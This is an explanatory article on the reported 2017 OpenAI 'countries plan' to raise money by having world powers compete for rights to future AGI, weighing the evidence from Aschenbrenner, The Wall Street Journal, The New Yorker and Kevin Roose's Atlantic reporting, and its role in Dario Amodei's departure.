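# The reported OpenAI plan to sell AGI to world powers, and Dario Amodei's departure

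## What was OpenAI between 2015 and 2020, and who were the people involved?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Dario Amodei joined the next year and later ran much of its research. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

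In late September 2026 The Atlantic published the journalist Kevin Roose's account of why Amodei left OpenAI. Roose described a 2017 idea, known internally as the "countries plan", to raise money by having governments compete for rights to the advanced AI that OpenAI hoped to build. He also described a wish at OpenAI in 2020 to give the musician Kanye West early access to GPT-3, a model developed under Amodei's leadership.

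### A nonprofit for building AGI

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines it in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter contains no test for deciding when a system meets this definition. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked several key ideas for building AGI, so a government that paid for it that year would have been buying a claim on research that might never succeed.

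OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, using the term "human-level AI" and not yet AGI. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, argued that such a system could do enormous good or damage, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. They wanted there to be a leading laboratory by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They thought a nonprofit would leave researchers free to work toward that end because it has no shareholders waiting for a return. They also said OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. On an early mission page, OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AGI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

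OpenAI was legally a public charity, a 501(c)(3) organization under American tax law. In a letter to California's attorney general, lawyers for OpenAI (2025) wrote that the founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. In November 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

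The founders announced $1 billion in pledges from a group that included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud-computing business, but the nonprofit received much less. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk pressed for the larger figure and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), in a statement about its dispute with Musk, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from all other donors. Musk put his contribution at a similar figure, $38 million, in testimony quoted by Legum (2026) in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

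### Why money ran short in 2017

The trouble began in 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a complex strategy game, and its researchers found that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. OpenAI (2024) released the emails in which they worked out what this meant in December 2024, while Musk was suing it over its change of structure. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, so they are one side's selection, but they were written at the time, before the lawsuit. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

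Sutskever explained the technical reason in an email of 12 June 2017. In earlier years, a large cluster of computers let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university group could keep pace with Google. New methods let laboratories join hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in similar time. He estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times bigger than before to compete.

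A month later, when OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 employees, Sutskever said he wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. Wealthy donors could cover the first year's bill but not the later ones, and he called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control".

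Musk and the other leaders agreed that summer that OpenAI would need a profit-making company, because investors would put in more money than donors would. On 21 July Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a three-step path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a profit-making research and hardware company from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. In the published part of the email, he did not explain the third step or mention a sale or more than one government.

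The talks with Musk broke down over control. He wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that these terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much. Musk answered that afternoon that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI now needed money for its payroll as well as for the future costs it had forecast, and Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations.

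Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, whose 2026 article the Greek outlet To Vima republished, date the countries plan to the fall of 2017. OpenAI's leaders also considered another unusual idea, an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organization raises money by selling a new cryptocurrency, but they had dropped it by January 2018. Musk thought OpenAI would lose its credibility if it held one. He proposed folding the laboratory into his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018 after the others declined. OpenAI says he put its chance of success at zero. Legum notes that Musk cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. Both could have been reasons for his departure.

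OpenAI's lasting answer came in March 2019 with OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, explained that the purpose was "in particular to raise more capital". Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. The main events, in order, were:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June to September 2017 | OpenAI's leaders look for a way to raise billions of dollars; Musk stops his funding |
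| Fall 2017 | The countries plan comes up inside OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves |
| Early 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, with a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI first |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its profit-making arm |
| 2019 | OpenAI presents GPT-2; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| Summer 2020 | A small number of chosen users get access to GPT-3 |
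| December 2020 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and others leave |
| 2021 | The departing group starts Anthropic |

### Who held which post

Titles at OpenAI changed during these years, so the posts people hold today are a poor guide to who could decide what in 2017. Sam Altman was then co-chair with Musk, and also president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young companies. He took on more of the leadership after Musk left. The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* dates his appointment as chief executive to 2019, so he was not yet in that post when the countries plan came up.

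Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same title at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, started as research director and later became chief scientist.

Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and biophysicist. He worked on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu and then at Google Brain before joining OpenAI in mid-2016. He first worked on safety there and later became a research director. Hagey and Jin report that in 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research and Altman agreed. Daniela Amodei had worked at Stripe, where she became friends with Brockman, who recruited her to OpenAI. She managed engineers, handled hiring and for a time co-led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford.

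Jack Clark was OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director when he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He told its members that AI software spreads easily and runs on standard hardware, so traditional control regimes did not seem to fit it.

Page Hedley, a lawyer, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI from 2017 to 2018, according to Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry. Amodei hired him. Brockman reportedly began to see a way to raise money during a presentation Hedley gave to the leadership on how AI developers and governments might cooperate.

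Several of these people now have a stake in how the story is told. Clark and both Amodeis co-founded a direct competitor. Hedley was the main author of a 2025 letter asking two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and he told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Altman and Brockman have reason to defend OpenAI. Documents from 2017 are therefore stronger evidence than recollections from 2026, though those recollections may still be accurate.

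### What Amodei worked on

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers trained it on a very large collection of writing. In training, the program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions it can continue almost any passage, including by answering a question or translating a sentence. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, made it practical to train much larger models.

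Amodei's central belief was that size mattered more than ingenuity. On his speech recognition team at Baidu, performance had risen steadily as they enlarged the model and gave it more data and computing power. Big Technology (2025), a newsletter that profiled him, says this early work contributed to what researchers now call scaling laws, the observation that increasing computing power, data and model size together improves performance predictably, without a new method.

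At OpenAI, Dario Amodei put the argument into an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had held the hypothesis since 2017 and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, so the idea may be a year older than the document. The document covered AI in general, not only language models. At the time, many researchers treated robotics, reasoning and game-playing as separate problems, each with its own methods.

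If bigger models are reliably better, a laboratory that wants to lead must keep raising more money for chips. This complicates the story of Amodei's departure, because he objected to one way of raising the money while his own research strengthened the case for needing it.

He also worked on making models behave as people want. His website describes him as a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. OpenAI tried the technique on GPT-2, and developers later used it widely to turn language models into usable assistants.

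GPT-2 was essentially GPT-1 made about ten times larger, and it could write and answer questions with some coherence. GPT-3 was a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei between 50% and 60% of its computing power for the project. GPT-3 could summarize, translate and write code well enough to surprise independent researchers.

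By 2020, Amodei directed OpenAI's most important technical project and over half of its scarcest resource. He did not have the final word on when to release a model, whom to hire or dismiss, how to deploy the technology or how OpenAI presented itself. He told Big Technology that these are "not things that you control just by training the models".

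## What did the September 2026 reports say, and where did they come from?

The reports that spread at the end of September 2026 retold one long article by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic. Long Yue of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published one of the fullest summaries. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* dates Roose's findings to 29 September and follows his article from Amodei's arrival at OpenAI to the present feud between OpenAI and Anthropic.

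Roose described a gradual loss of trust that began in 2017 with the plan to sell AGI to world powers and continued with disputes over the terms of Microsoft's investment and over which customers could try GPT-3. The offer to Kanye West dates from the same period as the customer dispute. In 2020 Amodei asked for his safety team to have the power to stop product releases. OpenAI refused, and in December he and six colleagues announced at a company-wide video meeting that they were leaving.

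### Roose's book, his method and his position

The article came out of Roose's work on *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build AGI. Kirkus Reviews (2026) gives its publication date as 6 October 2026 and calls it the "best single explainer" of how AI came about. When Farrar, Straus and Giroux bought the book, Publishers Weekly (2025) described Roose as a technology columnist at the New York Times and a host of the podcast Hard Fork.

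The publisher's description, carried by the bookseller Booktopia, mentions more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with unpublished company documents and research memos. *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), adds that Roose obtained internal emails and chat logs. The interviews cover three companies and about ten years, but several retellings put the figure of 150 near the top, where a reader may take it as the number of people who confirmed the countries plan. Both Chinese summaries put the number of Roose's sources for the plan itself at five, and neither names them.

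Roose's employer, The New York Times, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, more than a year before Roose sold the book. The suit concerns the use of newspaper articles to train AI models and is unrelated to what OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017, but readers should know about it. Roose also has strong views on AI. Kirkus quotes him as writing that he is "worried about the harms these brilliant machines may cause", which is closer to Amodei's public position than to the view that such fears are exaggerated. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), an interview that appeared on 1 October, uses his description of AI as "very intelligent, charming sociopaths" in its headline.

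Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, about seven weeks after the article appeared (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). OpenAI was preparing a listing too. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported in June that Anthropic had announced a confidential filing with American regulators on 1 June and that OpenAI had followed a week later. Each company wanted to be first, because the first listing would influence how investors valued both. An unflattering history of either company therefore mattered commercially that autumn. However, the book was under contract by April 2025, over a year before the filings, and the article came out a week before the book did, so the dates are not evidence of anyone's motive.

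### How the story came out, from 2024 to 2026

The core of the story had been public for about two years. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that "several years ago" the company's leaders had planned to finance and sell AGI by getting the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against one another. He was surprised that the company would have been willing to sell to China and Russia. He also disliked the method, which he described as playing governments off against each other by telling each one that China would act if that government didn't.

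Aschenbrenner's account was hearsay. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that he had heard the story "from multiple people". He had not been at OpenAI in 2017, and in the remarks Al-Sibai quoted, he named nobody and cited no document. He was also in open dispute with the company, which had accused him of leaking information. He said the trouble began when he warned its leaders that the Chinese Communist Party might steal its technical secrets. OpenAI told Business Insider that it disagreed with his characterization of its work. Al-Sibai asked the company specifically about the bidding war, but the article includes no reply. Aschenbrenner's remark is weak evidence about what happened in 2017, but it does show that several people were telling a recognizable version of the story by 2024, well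 before either company filed to sell shares.

Nearly two years later, in late March 2026, The Wall Street Journal published Hagey and Jin's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, which To Vima republished. The article traced the idea to Brockman and to Hedley's presentation. It also reported that Amodei thought selling AGI to rival powers was "tantamount to treason" and that he considered quitting. He left three years later. According to To Vima's version, the founders of Anthropic left over safety, but also because of personal wounds and contests over power and credit.

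The New Yorker followed in April with a long investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The countries plan was one episode in it. Much of the rest concerned Altman's honesty and the board's attempt to remove him in 2023. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's commentary on the piece, notes that this material included seventy pages of internal messages that Sutskever had assembled against Altman and Brockman. Futurism's retelling, *Mutual AI Destruction*, takes the year 2017 and the internal name "countries plan" from the investigation.

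Farrow and Marantz also had better evidence. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, they had reviewed documents from the time, and Jack Clark described the plan to them under his own name. Clark was at OpenAI when its leaders discussed the plan, so he was a much better witness than Aschenbrenner, despite his stake in Anthropic. OpenAI responded that people had only exchanged high-level ideas about encouraging cooperation between nations.

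Roose's September article added three things. He had five sources with knowledge of the plan. He attributed it to Sutskever as well as Brockman, which matters because Sutskever later turned against Altman. He also had an email that Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017, objecting to the plan on moral grounds and warning that it would worsen an arms race. The email is the most valuable of the three because Amodei wrote it when he had no rival company to promote and no reason to expect a journalist to read it, so he cannot have made up his objection after leaving. It shows only how Amodei understood the proposal, and Brockman and Sutskever may have understood it differently. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.

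The four accounts support one another less than their number suggests, because the same people may have spoken to Aschenbrenner, the Journal, The New Yorker and Roose. Only a small group was close enough to OpenAI's leadership in 2017 to know about the plan, so the five sources in one article and the "multiple people" in another could be almost entirely the same. The documents do not have this problem, so the last two stages count for more than the first two.

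### Where the short versions mislead

Most people read the story as a headline or a summary of a few sentences, and some details changed in the retelling. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026), a summary of the Journal's investigation, gives 2021 as the year Amodei left OpenAI. Anthropic started that year, but both Chinese summaries of Roose's article put the announcement of his exit in December 2020. The gap is only a few weeks or months, but confusing the two events obscures their order. Harvey also describes a stronger reaction to the plan, writing that Amodei nearly quit "on the spot", while the Journal reported that he considered quitting.

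A bigger change concerns why Amodei left. The headline of International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) ends with the words "Before Dario Amodei's Exit". Both episodes did come before his exit, but so did everything else that happened at OpenAI in those years, and a reader will naturally take "before" to mean "because of". The line below the headline was more careful, saying only that the proposals "reportedly deepened tensions". 龙 went further, presenting the plan as the root of the split. Yet the same summary concedes that the later incidents might not have made anyone resign individually. 量子位 likewise calls them individually indecisive, and says the last negotiations failed over the veto on product releases. So even the retellings that open with a single cause go on to describe several that accumulated. Amodei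 stayed for three years after his email about the plan, and accepted a promotion during that time.

By mid-October, the story was also appearing in character sketches. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, opens with Roose's book and tries to explain the business strategies and conflicts of the men who run AI companies by what motivates each of them. This approach emphasizes a clash of personalities over the question of how OpenAI would pay for its computers, which the company faced in 2017.

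The same International Business Times UK headline mentions both the "deals" with foreign powers and the courting of West, but the two episodes were about three years apart and involved different things. In 2017, before even GPT-1 existed, the governments would have paid for rights to a future AGI. West would have tried GPT-3, a working program.

The United States also tends to drop out. Al-Sibai's headline in 2024 spoke of an "AGI Bidding War With China and Russia", and International Business Times UK mentioned only those two countries in its headline in 2026, although both articles name the United States in the text. Leaving it out turns an auction that the American government could have entered into a sale to America's adversaries behind its back. Amodei objected even with the United States among the bidders, but the two proposals would be very different in law and in politics. The accounts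 themselves vary on who was to take part and what they would get:

| Account | Governments | What they were to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, quoted by Al-Sibai | United States, China, Russia | Bid against each other to buy AGI |
| The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | The nuclear powers on the UN Security Council | Buy AGI |
| The New Yorker, April 2026, quoted by PC Gamer | World powers, including China and Russia | Compete, perhaps in a bidding war |
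| Roose, September 2026, summarized by 龙 | United States and other major powers | Bid at auction for rights to future AGI |
| Roose, September 2026, summarized by 量子位 | United States, China, Russia and others | Provide money and compete for priority in using future AGI |

The Journal's version would add Britain and France as buyers, since they are also nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council. None of the five excludes the United States.

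The last two rows describe the same article differently, which is a reason for caution with all second-hand versions. One describes buying rights at an auction, and the other describes paying for a chance to use something first, which is not quite the same. The two summaries also disagree on smaller matters. Both report that someone at Anthropic called the company's growth a disaster brought on by success, but 龙 attributes the remark to Daniela Amodei and 量子位 to Jack Clark. 龙 also dates Dario Amodei's 26-page essay on the "big blob of compute" to 2017, a year earlier than his own recollection suggests. The summaries are reasonably reliable for the outline of Roose's story, where they agree, but less so for exact wording or who said what.

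量子位 and 龙 disagree about how the plan began, which bears directly on what OpenAI intended. 量子位 says the leadership first imagined an international alliance whose members would develop AGI together and share its benefits and the work of managing its risks, and that this idea gradually turned into a competition for access. 龙 leaves out the alliance and starts with the auction, described as a proposal that Brockman and Sutskever devised to raise money. If OpenAI described the episode as a discussion of international cooperation, that would be understandable under 量子位's account but would look evasive under 龙's.

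## What was the "countries plan", and did OpenAI mean to sell AGI?

Both versions begin with the shortage of money after Musk stopped his funding in September 2017. OpenAI had already sought help from the US government. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman met American intelligence officials that summer and told them China had started an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied that he had heard things. He repeated the claim in later meetings and once promised an official evidence, but never provided it. The official looked into the claim, found no sign of such a project and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

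Altman reportedly argued that Washington should fund OpenAI because a rival might build AGI first. American laboratories often ask Washington for money, but this argument matters because the countries plan reused it for several governments at once.

OpenAI's founders had also expected for some time that a state would become involved. In 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. It would start with private money, but he warned that the national security stakes could eventually force the US government to take control of OpenAI, perhaps by nationalizing it and moving its work to a bunker in the desert. Brockman's email of July 2017 listed an undated "Government project" as the last stage, which fits the same expectation.

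### From Hedley's presentation to Brockman's counterproposal

That fall Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race in AI. In The New Yorker's account, AI laboratories would form a coalition, which would later coordinate with an international body resembling NATO to make sure developers deployed the technology safely. Hagey and Jin give OpenAI a larger role. The nonprofit would coordinate the other AI companies, and later coordinate between them and the American government, as a step toward an international system. The two accounts are compatible, and neither includes any payment to OpenAI.

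According to Hedley, Brockman did not understand how the proposal would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and whatever Hedley said, he came back to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Farrow and Marantz, citing several interviews and contemporaneous records, report that Brockman then made a counterproposal in which OpenAI would profit from the rivalry between major states, including China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other. Clark later explained the idea as one in which a country that refused to pay would have to worry about the countries that did.

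Hedley wanted governments and companies to hold back together, while Brockman's version would raise money only if governments competed. But both involved OpenAI, several great powers and an arrangement for sharing AGI, which helps explain why people from the same company later described the episode so differently.

Amodei asked which governments Brockman had in mind. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman answered that he meant the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. This is a safety argument of sorts. A state that had AGI alone might dominate the others, or frighten them into attacking first, and Brockman presumably thought that giving it to all the established nuclear powers would preserve the balance between them. To Hedley, the thinking seemed to be that this approach had worked for nuclear weapons, so there was no reason it wouldn't work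 for AI.

Selling to all five nuclear powers differs from a bidding war, though, because countries that will all receive AGI have little to bid for except getting it first or using it most. The version in 量子位, where governments pay for a chance at priority use, would reconcile the two. No account describes the rules, and quite possibly nobody at OpenAI had settled them.

### Why sell it early?

Roose added a rationale, which he attributed to both Brockman and Sutskever. In 龙's summary, they thought AGI would matter so much to national security that a government would eventually take it from any private company. They reasoned that since OpenAI would have to hand it over anyway, it might as well sell it now and use the money to develop it.

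The prediction was not unusual for OpenAI, since Altman had said much the same in 2015. The conclusion is harder to defend, because the American government is the one with the power to seize a laboratory in San Francisco. If OpenAI's leaders expected it to take over, they had a reason to make a deal with it while they could still bargain, but no reason to invite China or Russia. To justify including those countries, they would also have had to argue that AGI in the hands of a single state would endanger everyone else, which is close to what Brockman reportedly told Amodei about the world order. The argument is coherent with that addition, but its two halves come from different articles, and nobody reports having heard them as one argument.

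Even then, expecting to lose a dangerous technology by force is a poor reason to sell it, unless selling early lets the seller set conditions. In 2017 OpenAI could have asked for inspections or limits on military use, for example, but none of the accounts mentions any conditions.

The plan also seems inconsistent with the email that Sutskever and Brockman had sent Musk on 20 September, in which they wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They were objecting to control by one man, and may have believed that dividing AGI among rival states would guard against the same danger, although two of the buyers would have been autocracies.

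### How far did the idea get?

Hedley hoped his colleagues would drop the idea. Instead, according to several people involved and documents from the time, OpenAI's executives seemed to become more excited about it. They explained it in some detail at a company meeting and discussed it with at least one potential donor. One person who heard a presentation of the plan recalled it to Roose, in paraphrase, as the sort of thing technology people say when they pitch a crazy start-up, an odd plan that ends with the government paying the bill.

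The conversation with the donor most strongly suggests that the plan was serious, because executives have less reason to raise an idea with a donor than with one another unless they want something to come of it. But nobody has reported that OpenAI approached a foreign government about the plan, named a price, drafted terms or asked its board to vote. Altman's meetings with intelligence officials took place before Hedley's presentation and concerned only American money.

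### The objections inside OpenAI

Hedley was aghast. He says his colleagues did not dispute that AGI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, yet they asked "what if we sold it to Putin?" His complaint identifies a real difficulty, because governments would pay a great deal for AGI only if it gave them great power over others, and the more power it gave them, the stronger the case against selling it.

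A junior researcher who heard the plan at the company meeting remembered thinking it was completely insane. Several employees talked about quitting. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei considered quitting, and he may have been one of those employees.

Amodei was open to involving governments. In early 2016, before he joined OpenAI, he had argued with Brockman about whether AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing. He objected to which governments would take part in the countries plan and what they would receive for their money.

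In December 2017, he emailed his objections to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. 龙 and 量子位 each report parts of the email. Amodei wrote that the plan would intensify an arms race, the opposite of the purpose of Hedley's presentation. He also warned that it could lead to human-rights atrocities, and that OpenAI might lose control over how the countries used AGI because their political systems and positions differed. Losing control would make it harder to prevent atrocities. A seller can cut off or sue an ordinary customer who misuses a product, but neither threat would do much to deter a nuclear-armed state that already has the technology.

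According to 量子位, Amodei thought a more fundamental problem was how OpenAI could show that it was working for all of humanity once it began trading the future use of AGI for money. 龙 reports the same point as a warning about OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Unlike the fear of atrocities, this objection would apply even if every bidder were a peaceful democracy, because OpenAI was a charity that had promised to spread the benefits of AGI as widely and evenly as possible, and an auction gives priority to whoever can pay most.

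Brockman and Sutskever could have answered that a laboratory without money would build nothing, and that AGI would then probably come from Google, which had made no such promise to humanity. Any large source of funds would want something in return, and the investors who came in after 2019 got a claim on OpenAI's profits. Anthropic later faced a milder form of the problem. Farrow and Marantz report that in 2025 Amodei told his employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators". But a share of the profits is a smaller concession than a right to use AGI, because it does not give the investor a weapon or a means of surveillance, which is what Amodei feared in 2017 that governments would get.

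### Why did OpenAI drop it?

The New Yorker and The Atlantic agree that OpenAI had a plan by this name and that money was the motive. They differ on several other points, and the two Chinese summaries of Roose's article add a disagreement of their own:

| Point | The New Yorker, April 2026 | The Atlantic, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposed it | Brockman | Brockman and Sutskever (龙) |
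| How it began | As Brockman's answer to Hedley's proposal for international coordination | As an auction (龙), or as an international alliance that turned into a competition (量子位) |
| Why it ended | Several employees talked about quitting | Microsoft became an investor (龙) |
| Main evidence | Hedley and Clark by name, other interviews, documents | Five unnamed people, Amodei's email |

The accounts of how the plan began are easier to reconcile than they look. Hedley presented a scheme for cooperation, the leadership may have taken an interest in some form of it, and Brockman wanted to know where the money would come from. The accounts may differ because some people remember how the proposed alliance changed, while others remember only the final proposal, which they would describe as an auction.

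Sutskever's part is less certain. Neither The New Yorker nor Hagey and Jin describe him as an author of the plan. But he and Brockman ran OpenAI from day to day and had written to Musk jointly that September, so a joint proposal would fit how they worked. Amodei addressed his December email to both of them, which suggests he thought Sutskever was partly responsible for the plan or could at least stop it. The email does not show that Sutskever came up with it.

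The accounts of how the plan ended differ partly on dates. The New Yorker reports that OpenAI abandoned the plan after the talk of resignations and before a gathering that Altman held in January 2018. Microsoft did not invest until 2019, so if The New Yorker's order of events is right, Microsoft's money cannot have stopped the plan. That order also fits Amodei's email, which would then date from the last weeks of the argument and may have helped end it.

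The staff probably forced the leadership to give up the countries plan, but Microsoft's billion could later have removed a reason to return to something like it. OpenAI still needed money after January 2018 and was still considering getting it from a state. According to Hedley's notes from September 2018, Altman said he was trying to decide whether OpenAI would "ever take tens of billions" from Saudi Arabia's public investment fund. 龙, compressing a long article, may have conflated the end of the plan with the effect of Microsoft's later investment.

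Hedley gave The New Yorker an uncharitable explanation for the retreat. He said Altman "would lose staff", and felt that this always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Hedley is inferring Altman's motives, and Altman could have cared about both. But the explanation fits the order of events, in which executives heard the moral objections first and gave way after people talked about leaving.

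### What OpenAI and the plan's reported authors have replied

OpenAI has answered twice. In April 2026 a representative told The New Yorker that people had casually discussed ideas "at a high level" about frameworks that might "encourage cooperation between nations". The representative compared them to "an International Space Station for AI" and called any attempt to portray it as more than that "utterly ridiculous". In September a spokesperson told The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international collaborative project, but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

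The September reply concedes a little more than the April one, because turning a company into an international project would change it drastically, whereas people exchange high-level ideas about cooperation at conferences. Neither reply mentions money, although the need for it is the only point on which all the detailed accounts of the plan agree.

The comparison with the space station is more helpful than OpenAI's critics might allow. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and several European countries operate the station jointly and divide its use roughly according to what each contributes. Governments therefore pay and get access in return, and nobody calls it a sale. An "International Space Station for AI" could have brought OpenAI money from governments in the same way. But the station's partners negotiate their shares, and none of them pays because it fears what the others will do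 with the station. A plan that raised money by making governments afraid of each other would be a different kind of arrangement, even if the eventual contract looked similar.

The New Yorker reports that Brockman maintains he never seriously entertained auctioning AI models to governments. Taken literally, that does not rule out his having discussed the idea, and it does not cover selling rights to a system that did not yet exist. But Farrow and Marantz were paraphrasing him, so the exact wording is weak evidence, and he may have meant a complete denial. Sutskever also spoke to them, about OpenAI's early recruiting and his pact with Altman and Brockman, but their article contains no comment from him on the countries plan. Neither Chinese summary of Roose's article contains one either, though Roose names him as one of the plan's two authors.

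### A brainstorm, a funding proposal or an international project?

The "countries plan" seems to have been more than a passing remark. Farrow and Marantz report that the idea had a name, that executives explained it to the company and took it to a potential donor, and that employees talked about resigning over it. Amodei probably wouldn't have written to several executives about it in December if it had come up once in the fall and gone no further. The evidence that it was only casual talk comes mainly from OpenAI's denials and from Hagey and Jin, who write that people at OpenAI "briefly batted around" the idea. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, summarizes their account as an early debate over whether AGI could one day be sold to governments. Farrow and Marantz also acknowledge that brainstorming often produces outlandish ideas.

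OpenAI's description of an international project has better support. Hedley proposed international coordination, and in 量子位's version the plan began as an alliance. Some of the evidence against OpenAI also fits this description. Amodei could have warned about human-rights abuses and thought the proposal close to treason even if Brockman had only suggested building AGI in partnership with Russia and China.

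Amodei's other objections fit much less well. An alliance that shared AGI among its members would have been an attempt to prevent an arms race, and OpenAI had promised to share AGI widely, so it is hard to see why he would have thought the plan would destroy OpenAI's legitimacy. His complaint about trading future use for money makes sense only if someone had proposed such a trade. Hedley's account is also awkward for OpenAI here, because he had proposed international coordination himself and is unlikely to have confused it with the counterproposal that appalled him.

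The evidence favors the remaining explanation, that the plan was a funding proposal, if "serious" means only that executives wanted to pursue it. They had not worked it out in any detail that has come to light. An event Altman held a few weeks later makes it more believable that OpenAI's leaders would have considered such a plan. In January 2018 he hosted an "A.G.I. weekend" at the Hotel Bel-Air in Los Angeles, with guests including at least seven billionaires and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about AI. Altman closed the event by pitching a global cryptocurrency "redeemable for the attention of the AGI". His idea was that once AGI was useful and safe enough, people everywhere would want to buy time on OpenAI's servers, and the tokens would entitle them to it.

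OpenAI's leaders considered the coin offering and then gave it up. Its buyers would not have had to be states, but like the governments in the countries plan, they would have paid years ahead to use a system that nobody knew how to build. Amodei noticed the resemblance, and in his notes he called the idea absurd and wondered whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens.

Farrow and Marantz drew on more than two hundred pages of documents related to Amodei, including internal emails, memos and the notes he kept for years on Altman and Brockman. Colleagues of his had circulated the collection in Silicon Valley, and Roose's copy of the December email could well have come from it. If so, the two articles share some of their documents, as they may share human sources. Amodei also wrote at least one passage of the notes after the event, with the quarrel in mind, because it describes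 the token pitch as "in retrospect" one of many red flags about Altman.

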